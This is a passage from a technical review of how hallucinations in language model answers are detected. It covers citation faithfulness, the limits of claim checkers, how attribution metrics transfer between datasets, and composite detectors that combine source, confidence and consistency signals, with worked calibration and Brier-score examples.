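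A second judge also helps, though less than an independent one would. GPT-5.4 agreed with 234 of the verifier's 284 correct flags but repeated 113 of its 235 mistakes. Flagging a claim only when both models reject it would raise the share of real errors among the flags from 47% to 61%, but would lose 50 correct flags. GPT-5.4 had written the answers, so it may share some of the misconceptions behind them.

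The verifier was also inconsistent. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, depending on the search method, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Those percentages leave out errors that no run flagged. Masimov and colleagues estimate from the doctor's review that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 claims, with a range of 95 to 963. Since the verifier correctly flagged 284 errors, this estimate suggests that it caught only about 39% of the total, with a range of 23% to 75%.

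The study's most encouraging result is that, after a model had rewritten the flagged claims, only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error that the verifier still flagged. That figure leaves out errors the verifier had accepted. The rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

Eight claims follow a different version of a guideline and are hard to classify. Masimov and colleagues don't count them as hallucinations, but someone who needs the current recommendation would probably count them as errors, which raises the total from 59 distinct claims to 67. If an answer only has to name the right guideline, a source check could catch at most 6 of the 67 (9%). If it also has to identify the right edition, these eight claims have a wrong source too, and the limit rises to 14 of 67 (21%).

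### Whether the model used the source

A model can answer from memory and then look for a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in late 2024 they reported it for up to 57% of citations. They tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, on real Google questions. After the model answered, they added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document. Then they asked the question again to see whether the model would cite that document for the phrase.

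| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared in the new answer. They show how easily a few added words could attract a citation, which suggests that the model was matching words, but they don't establish that 57% of its ordinary citations were afterthoughts. The highest rate also comes from one condition and one model that is now old.

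Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citation in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured how the model's preference for starting a citation changed. That preference depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

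They also amplified the components involved by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether the answers were right. This is good evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes in this model. Larger models may work differently, and the questions were short and about single facts.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to a model's internals. It replaces a value wherever it appears in the passages, including their titles, and asks the question again. The model used the passages if it reports the new value, and relied on memory if it reports the original. The test leaves out cases where the value appears in the question, and discards those where the model reports both values or neither.

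Some evidence that models answer from memory is less direct. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report on a contest in answering scientific questions, GPT-5.5 generally led the official leaderboard but scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness. A system built to check and repair citations scored 0.758. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mostly from memory. But this score measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so a low score could also mean the model used one document and cited another.

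A detector shouldn't treat an answer as wrong just because the model drew on memory. Dassen and colleagues compared supported and unsupported citations in two small Llama models, using four measures of the models' internal activity. The layers that store learned knowledge tended to contribute more to supported citations, which they attribute to the model confirming what it had read. Raising the risk score whenever a model draws on its memory could therefore penalize some of the best-supported answers.

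### Errors that claim checkers miss

The cardiology verifier was a small, cheap model, but stronger ones also miss errors when they compare text with a source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models of 2024 by asking them to list every detail in a summary that the original article didn't support. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the unsupported details, and 66% of the details it listed were in fact unsupported (an F1 score of 0.67).

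The researchers then examined 150 missed details from each model. The most common kind was true information that the article didn't contain, such as the correct name of an asteroid that the article left unnamed. To find out why the detectors missed these details, the researchers had annotators replace them with false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid. The detectors caught 88.1% of the false versions, although the article supported neither version.

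So a judge that is supposed to check an answer against a source partly checks it against its own memory instead. Missing a true detail does no harm if the goal is to find false answers, but the judge may also pass a false detail that matches its memory, even though the source would expose the error. A model-based source check is therefore less independent of confidence signals than it appears.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, analysed the unsupported passages that a newer model, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, missed on six kinds of task. Human annotators had marked 10,066 such passages, and the model completely missed 2,524 of them (25%). GPT-5.4 sorted the misses by cause.

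| Cause of the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the human annotators | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the first category is right, the model missed only about 900 passages, or 11% of the correctly marked ones. This figure assumes the annotators made no mistakes on the passages the model found. It also relies on GPT-5.4's judgements, which nobody checked by hand, and GPT-5.4 may overlook the same errors as a model from the same company.

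Many labels may be wrong, however. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled free of errors, they found errors in 128. Human labels can therefore be wrong in either direction, so the measured number of errors a detector misses can be too high or too low.

Whatever the true rate, the genuine misses resemble the errors in the cardiology audit. Most depart slightly from a real source, for example by stating a claim a little too broadly, and few are about where the information came from.

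### Do attribution metrics transfer between datasets?

A checker that works well on one dataset may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers on statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. The table gives the AUROC of three. The first is a general entailment model, BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

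| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

The entailment model is the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. It is again the best on HAGRID, so long answers alone don't explain the failure on LFQA. HAGRID's evidence is much shorter than LFQA's, which may partly explain the difference, but Ding and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. Doubling the amount of text the model could process didn't help.

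A scorer chosen for its results on other datasets can do poorly on a new one. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three of the first four datasets and used it on the one left out. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset. The average gap was only 0.044 when they always used MiniCheck, and recalibration can't recover either loss.

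Claude Opus 4.8, a large model acting as judge, was more stable, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the statements. Agreement between judges also cannot replace human labels. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 statements, they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with people (about 0.47).

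Detectors trained on one dataset have the same weakness. In Huang and Lane's comparison, a model trained on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.323 on those in another dataset, FaithBench. It had learned from summaries in which unsupported text was rare, and flagged too little elsewhere. A detector trained almost entirely on examples with errors flagged too much. Badly set thresholds could partly explain both failures, since F1 can't separate their effect from that of poor ranking. Ding and colleagues used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so their results show that ranking can fail too.

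### False and outdated sources

A source check should go beyond confirming the source's identity. A detector that compares every claim with the source passage can catch wrong thresholds, wrong patient groups and most of the other errors in the cardiology audit. The verifier in that audit was unreliable, but it still found many errors that an identity check would have missed, and better verifiers should find more.

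But even a perfect comparison has a limit of its own. Let $u$ be the share of errors that their sources support. Those errors pass, so the check can catch at most $1-u$. Here is an invented case with 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, in which neither check ever flags a right answer:

| Kind of error | Number | Identity check | Comparison with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer misidentifies its source | 3 | Caught | Caught |
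| The answer misreports the right source | 21 | Missed | Caught |
| The answer accurately reports a false or outdated source | 6 | Missed | Missed |
| AUROC | | 0.55 | 0.90 |

If the system then corrects the 24 errors that the comparison catches, the other six remain. The sources support all six, so running the same comparison again would find nothing. A clean result therefore doesn't show whether the sources are right.

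Making models rely more closely on their sources doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In the test from *Cited but Unused*, researchers replace the original value in a passage with a false one. A model that uses the passage reports the false value, while a model that ignores it gives the original value, which is usually true. The first model's citation is more faithful, but its answer is wrong, and a comparison with the edited passage would accept that answer and reject the other model's.

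Outdated sources are a more ordinary version of the same problem. Masimov and colleagues largely avoided it by checking claims against recent guidelines. If a hospital forgot to update its collection, the verifier would accept the old advice and flag the new wherever a recommendation had changed. A document's date or edition can reveal some of these cases, which is one reason to treat the edition as part of the source's identity.

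Checking a document's date won't reveal errors in a document that is current but wrong. Detecting those errors requires evidence from outside the document, such as a second source that doesn't derive from the first. If the sources disagree, the detector also needs a way to choose between them, and at least one composite detector has failed on conflicting sources.

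## Tests of detectors that combine source, confidence and consistency

A composite detector combines at least two kinds of signal into one score. A source check can catch a false answer that a model repeats every time, and disagreement between samples can reveal an error that the source check missed. The gain over a single signal depends on how much the signals overlap and how the detector combines them.

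### Ways to combine signals

There are five common methods:

- Averaging takes the mean of the scores. It needs no labelled answers, but the scores must be on the same scale.
- A weighted sum gives some scores more influence than others. Researchers either fix the weights in advance or choose the ones that work best on labelled answers.
- Logistic regression fits the weights so that the result is a probability of error.
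- Multiple testing compares each score with its usual values on right answers, and flags an answer if enough of the scores are unusual.
- A gate withholds an answer if a combined score crosses a threshold or if any one of several checks fails.

With scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, a typical logistic regression computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \ln\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. Fitted weights need a separate test set, because weights chosen on the test answers partly reflect luck.

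Researchers can also combine signals while they train a detector. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on a model's internal states as it answers, and another on its states as it judges that answer. Both classifiers use confidence signals. If the model judges its answer right, the answer and the judgement are either both right or both wrong; if it judges the answer wrong, exactly one of them is right. Training pushes the classifiers' outputs to fit this rule. Only the first classifier runs after training, so using the detector takes no extra computation. The researchers tested it on a held-out fifth of the data but measured only accuracy and F1, which don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

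### How averaging affects calibration

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example of two calibrated scores whose average is miscalibrated. Each score is either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Scores | Share of answers | Average score | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0% |
| One 0.25, one 0.75 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.75 | 25% | 0.75 | 100% |

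Each score is calibrated on its own. Of the answers that the first detector scores 0.25, half are never wrong and half are wrong 50% of the time, so 25% are wrong overall. But when both detectors give a score of 0.25, none of the answers are wrong. The detectors use different evidence, so their agreement should move the forecast further than either score does alone. An average can't do this because it can't fall outside the range of the scores it combines.

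The average still has a lower Brier score than either score alone, 0.156 compared with 0.188. Its discrimination component is 0.125, twice that of a single score, and this gain outweighs the rise in its miscalibration component from 0 to 0.031. Recalibrating the average would lower its Brier score to 0.125.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a formula for this effect. If calibrated forecasts are averaged with fixed weights, their average is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement between them. In the example, the average squared distance between the scores and their mean is 0.031. The averaged forecasts imply an expected Brier score of 0.219, which is 0.0625 worse than the actual score.

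The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averaging overconfident scores can improve calibration by making the scores less extreme. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an improvement for hallucination detectors when it blends a detector that checks an answer against its source with a probe of a second model's hidden states.

| Detector | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | 0.864 | 0.101 |
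| Probe | 0.894 | 0.073 |
| Blend | 0.924 | 0.037 |

The blend improved both discrimination and calibration. The probe helped most where the source check was weakest. On summaries, the source check had an AUROC of 0.746 and the probe had 0.838. The source check was slightly better than the probe on text written from structured data.

If averaging does make scores too cautious, a second step can correct them. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the beta-transformed linear pool, which adjusts the average using a curve with two fitted parameters. When both parameters are 2, for example, the curve changes 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.75 to 0.84, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. When both are 1, the average stays the same.

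Fitting a combination doesn't guarantee a better score. On the German credit data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado combined a logistic regression and a random forest, first with a simple average and then with a second logistic regression fitted on separate data. The second logistic regression had about half the estimated miscalibration of the average (0.006 against 0.013), but both combinations had a Brier score of 0.17, the same as the random forest alone.

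### How much each signal adds

The fall in a detector's Brier score when a signal is added measures how much that signal contributes. The signal can come from comparing each answer with a source or from testing whether repeated answers agree.

| Source check | Repeated answers | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Disagree | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Fails | Agree | 10 | 7 | 70% |
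| Passes | Disagree | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Passes | Agree | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Forecasting a 30% chance of error for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.21. With the source check alone, the best forecasts are 70% for answers that fail and 20% for those that pass, which gives a score of 0.170. Consistency alone gives 0.1795, and both signals together give 0.146. The combined improvement over the constant forecast is 0.064, but each signal's share of it depends on which is added first.

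| Signal | Fall if entered first | Fall if entered second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.0400 | 0.0335 | 0.0368 |
| Consistency | 0.0305 | 0.0240 | 0.0272 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that each fall equals the mean squared change in the forecast, if the forecasts before and after are the true error rates given the evidence available at each step. Adding consistency second doesn't change the forecast for the 20 answers that failed the source check, because 70% of them are wrong whether or not the repeated answers agree. It splits the 80 that passed, which have a 20% risk of error, into 20 with a 50% risk and 60 with a 10% risk, so the fall is $0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.024$.

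Averaging each signal's contribution over the possible orders divides the whole improvement between the signals without favouring either. Game theorists call each signal's share its Shapley value. Three signals can be added in six orders, so the calculation needs the Brier score for every combination of them, including none. For a developer who already has a source check, the relevant figure is 0.024, the benefit of adding consistency.

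These falls come entirely from discrimination because every forecast in the example is calibrated. With real detectors, researchers should recalibrate each combination before comparing it with the others. Otherwise, they could credit a new signal for correcting scores that were too high.

The two checks have the same AUROC, 0.690, although the source check lowers the Brier score more. Together they reach an AUROC of 0.805, so two signals with the same AUROC can still add a lot to each other.

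The method of combining the scores also matters. This table shows forecasts for the same four groups from two methods. One averages the two calibrated scores. The other is a logistic regression without an interaction term, the term that would let the effect of one check depend on the other.

| Group | Actual error rate | Average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fails, answers disagree | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
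| Source fails, answers agree | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Source passes, answers disagree | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Source passes, answers agree | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.153 |

Both methods put the groups in an acceptable order, so their discrimination component is the full 0.064 and recalibration would lower either Brier score to 0.146. The logistic regression is miscalibrated because disagreement raises its predicted odds of error by the same factor whether or not the source check failed, while in this example disagreement affects the actual odds only when the check passed.

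Of the 30 errors, the source check alone catches 7, the consistency check alone catches 10, both catch 7, and neither catches the other 6. The checks therefore disagree about 17 errors, and Chauhan uses this disagreement to measure how well two detectors complement each other. Some of the 6 missed errors could be answers that a model repeats every time because it accurately reproduces a false source.

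No combination of the two checks can separate those 6 errors from the 54 right answers in the same group. A third signal that identified them perfectly would lower the Brier score by another $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.054$, a larger reduction than either of the first two signals adds.

### The calibrated pipeline of 2024

In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) calibrated up to ten scores separately, combined them with logistic regression and tested the result on held-out data. This early test of composite detectors is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old, but it is one of the few to report Brier scores.

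| Dataset | Main signals | Brier score, best single signal | Brier score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Confidence and consistency | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| HaluEval summaries | Source and confidence | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| BIG-bench | Confidence | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| FEVER | Source and confidence | 0.063 | 0.054 |

The largest gain was on TriviaQA, the only one of the four datasets with consistency signals. About 31% of the answers there were wrong, so a constant forecast of that rate would score about 0.214. The best single signal improved on that score by 0.071 and the combination by 0.104.

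Most of the gain probably came from discrimination, because the researchers had already calibrated the single scores, but they didn't report discrimination and calibration separately. Their calibration method also added information of its own, because it adjusted scores differently for different groups of similar questions and answers.

Combining signals also saved computing time. SelfCheckGPT plus P(True) did as well with three model calls per answer as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. The two methods measure different things, so the confidence signal from P(True) replaced several samples.

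### Weighted averages of confidence and consistency

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested a weighted average of consistency scores, token probabilities and verdicts from judge models, with no source signal. They used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and 15 extra answers per question. They chose the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth served once as the test set.

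For Gemini, the weighted average had the best or second-best AUROC on four of the six datasets. The table shows its F1 scores for identifying correct answers. These scores also depend on a threshold, which the researchers tuned together with the weights.

| Dataset | Best single score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
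| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts of varying fame) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The weighted average clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K. This comparison favours the single scores, because the table uses whichever one turned out best on each dataset. The lowest token probability in an answer, for example, worked well on NQ-Open but was among the worst scores on GSM8K. Combining scores helped mainly by protecting against choosing the wrong one.

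Any gain in AUROC was a gain in discrimination, and the averaged score could still be badly miscalibrated. The researchers also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but it did worse than most of the individual scores. Valentin and colleagues had better results with it, possibly because they calibrated the scores first.

Consistency signals might add little if confidence signals already contain the same information. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared the two on PopQA and TriviaQA, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Confidence in the first token of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, while agreement in meaning between several sampled answers had 0.793. This weakens the case for replacing confidence with repeated sampling. Sampling could still improve a detector that also uses confidence, since two signals with similar AUROCs can catch different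 errors.

Combining signals of only one kind, such as confidence, can also improve discrimination. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their internal subnetworks, called experts. For one of these models, OLMoE, a trained classifier that combined several internal confidence signals had an average AUROC of 0.882, 0.197 higher than the best single signal from the experts.

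### Multiple testing

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined four consistency scores, all based on 20 answers to the same question. They used no source or confidence checks. Their method has no weights to fit, but it needs a calibration set, for which they used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly.

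Each score for a new question gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of the 1,000 questions with a score at least as high. A p-value of 0.03 means that only about 3% of correctly answered questions look as risky. The method sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if, for any $j$,

$$q_{(j)} \le t\,\frac{j}{K}.$$

With four scores and a target of at most 10% false alarms, the theory gives a $t$ of about 0.048, apart from a small safety margin. The limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. If the p-values are 0.030, 0.031, 0.034 and 0.200, the smallest is above its limit of 0.012, but the third smallest is below its limit of 0.036, so the method flags the question. Three moderately unusual scores can therefore trigger a flag, just as one extreme score can.

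The researchers tested four models on TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text, and adjusted $t$ to produce 10% false alarms. The combination had the highest AUROC in six of the eight tests, by 0.005 to 0.015. At 10% false alarms, it caught the most errors in only three tests.

As with the weighted average, the main benefit of the combination was reliability. For DeepSeek-v2-Lite, a score based on shared wording did best on CoQA, catching 73% of errors compared with the combination's 68%. On TriviaQA, the same score caught only 45%, while the combination caught 91%.

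The high detection rates are partly due to how the questions were labelled. A question counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 answers matched the reference. If a model gave 12 right answers and 8 different wrong ones, the question counted as a hallucination. The labels therefore partly reflected disagreement between answers, which is also what the consistency scores measured.

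The gains were in discrimination. A p-value compares a question's score with the scores of correctly answered questions, so converting it into a probability of error also requires the base rate of errors and the distribution of scores for wrong answers.

### RACE for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith is headquartered. Three of four outputs name New York, but their reasoning refers to different companies. Comparing only the final answers would miss most of this disagreement.

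Their detector, RACE, first uses a small trained model to reduce the reasoning to its main steps. It then adds up four signals with equal weights:

- how much the final answers vary
- how often the main reasoning contradicts the reasoning in five other samples
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the other samples' answers, judged from token probabilities
- how many of the names in the full reasoning are missing from the shortened version

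RACE mostly uses consistency signals, along with some token probabilities, and does not check answers against a source. It had a higher AUROC than the existing detectors in 27 of 28 combinations of seven reasoning models and four datasets. Using five of the models on the HotpotQA dataset, the researchers also tested each signal alone and measured how much performance dropped when they removed it.

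| Signal | AUROC alone | AUROC lost if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in reasoning | 0.75–0.80 | 0.020–0.033 |
| Variation in answers | 0.74–0.78 | 0.002–0.022 |
| Fit between reasoning and answers | 0.67–0.69 | 0.002–0.007 |
| Names missing from the shortened reasoning | 0.51–0.57 | 0.001–0.004 |

The credit each signal gets depends on the order in which the signals are considered. Variation in answers is a good detector alone, but removing it from the combination usually reduces performance only slightly, because the other signals carry much of the same information. For one model, contradictions in reasoning did slightly better alone than all four signals together (0.798 against 0.797).

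In four further tests, the researchers fitted the weights on 20% of the data and tested on the rest, which raised AUROC by 0.004 to 0.045 over equal weights. The best weights varied between models and datasets. The weights don't directly measure each signal's importance, because the four signals have different scales.

RACE's gains are all in discrimination. Its score is a sum of entropies and proportions, not a probability, and the study didn't measure calibration.

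### A meta-classifier that ranked worse

Adding a signal can make a detector worse. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to compare answers with their sources in the HaluEval dataset. They also ran it 20 times with random parts switched off, a technique called MC Dropout, to measure the average and spread of its scores.

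A logistic regression meta-classifier combined the original score, the MC Dropout average, the variation and the similarity between the source and the answer. It was fitted on a validation set and tested on 4,500 other examples.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.913 | 0.977 |
| MC Dropout average | 0.932 | 0.978 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.920 | 0.979 |
| Meta-classifier | 0.931 | 0.960 |

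Chundru and Biswas attribute the loss to the similarity signal, which they describe as nearly random. Its AUROC alone was about 0.38, which is worse than chance. Reversing the signal would give about 0.62, and logistic regression can do this by giving the signal a negative weight. The loss therefore can't be fully explained by the signal being uninformative.

Alternatively, the two main scores may have been so close to 0 or 1 for most answers that the weaker signals determined the order among them. That could lower AUROC without changing many decisions at the threshold, which would fit the almost unchanged accuracy. Refitting the meta-classifier without the similarity signal would show whether that signal lowered AUROC.

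All the signals came from comparing the answer with its source. MC Dropout measures the uncertainty of the detector, not of the model that wrote the answer, so the test doesn't show what confidence or consistency adds to a source check. Removing the source lowered the detector's F1 by only 1% for short answers to questions, but by 24% for summaries.

The meta-classifier had slightly better accuracy than the simple average but worse discrimination. The paper reports no measure of calibration, although it adjusts the original classifier's probabilities with temperature scaling.

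### An abstention gate and conflicting sources

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that withholds poorly supported answers. It combines one simple source signal with two consistency signals, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- agreement, $A$, is the share of three samples that give the most common answer
- stability, $P$, is the overlap between answers to the original question and to a reworded one
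- coverage, $C$, is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text

The gate blocks an answer if

$$1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55.$$

Hintsanen set the equal weights and the threshold without fitting them to data. The test used three OpenAI models and 50 items, ten of each of five kinds. Some items had enough information to answer the question. The right response to the others was to decline, because the supplied text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt pressed the model to answer without evidence.

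The table shows how often each model gave an answer that Hintsanen counted as a hallucination. The second method was an instruction to the model to decline if it lacked evidence, and the last combined that instruction with the gate.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction to decline | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% |
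| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The gate failed most often when two sources contradicted each other. It let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten such items. The models picked one source and repeated its answer, so agreement was at least 0.67 and stability at least 0.46. Coverage was at least 0.26, because the answer's words appeared in the chosen source. Even these minimum values give a combined score of 0.54, just below the threshold at which the gate blocks an answer.

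All three signals failed for the same reason, so combining them gave little protection. Better weights might block some of these answers, but none of the signals measures whether the sources disagree. Hintsanen suggests separately checking the supplied text for contradictions. This check wouldn't depend on the model's answer, so it could still work when the model was consistent.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no hallucinations with the instruction alone, so their results don't support Hintsanen's conclusion that reducing hallucinations almost to zero required both the instruction and the gate. For GPT-3.5, adding the gate prevented one more hallucination in 50 items. But the gate never blocked an answerable question, while the instruction made the two newer models decline one of ten.

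A second test used 100 questions without any supplied text and counted every answer as a hallucination. The instruction alone made GPT-3.5 decline 62 of them, and adding the gate raised the number declined to 100. However, a gate that blocked everything would also score perfectly. Coverage is always zero without a text, so an answer passes only if agreement and stability add up to at least 1.35 out of 2.

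Neither test measured calibration or AUROC, so we can't tell whether the gain came from better calibration or better discrimination. The outcome also differs from the one a hallucination detector predicts. When sources conflicted, Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination, even one that followed the correct source. The full system also takes a lot of computation, with about 22 model calls per question.

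### The missing comparison

None of these tests combines all three kinds of signal on the same dataset.

| Test | Source | Confidence | Consistency | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues, TriviaQA | No | Yes | Yes | Brier score |
| Valentin and colleagues, FEVER and HaluEval | Yes | Yes | No | Brier score |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | No | Yes | Yes | Discrimination on some datasets |
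| Multiple testing | No | No | Yes | Discrimination, slightly |
| RACE | No | Some | Yes | Discrimination |
| Chundru and Biswas | Yes | No | No | Accuracy, slightly, compared with a simple average; discrimination got worse |
| Hintsanen | Yes | No | Yes | Fewer unsupported answers |
| *Grounding Probes* | Yes | From a second model | No | Calibration and discrimination |

*HalluScan* comes closest in one respect, because it applied all three kinds of signal to the same 600 answers. But it scored each detector separately and didn't test a combination. None of the studies in the table splits the Brier score into its components for each combination of signals.

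A test of detectors that combine source, confidence and consistency would need questions paired with documents, some of which are false, outdated or contradictory. Current models would answer the questions, and people would label the answers true or false using evidence beyond the supplied documents.

The researchers would choose one detector of each kind in advance. For example, one could compare each claim with the source, another could probe the model's internal states, and a third could measure how well ten samples agree in meaning. The researchers would then divide the data into three parts, keeping all questions about the same document in the same part. They would fit the combinations on the first part, recalibrate them on the second, and test them on the third.

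Source, confidence and consistency signals can be used alone or together in seven combinations. For each combination, the study would report AUROC and the miscalibration and discrimination components, before and after recalibration. It could then average each signal's contribution over the six orders in which the signals can be added. It should do this separately for each dataset and include a baseline that uses only answer length.

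The results should also show which errors each combination misses, with separate figures for repeated errors, misreported sources and accurate reports of false sources. In a single overall figure, an improvement on the first two could hide a complete failure on the third.

Such a study would need many more than 100 answers. In the worked example, adding consistency to the source check lowers the Brier score by 0.024. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for that improvement would run from about −0.005 to 0.053, so the study couldn't rule out zero improvement. With 1,000, it would run from about 0.015 to 0.033. Studying rare kinds of error would take even larger samples.
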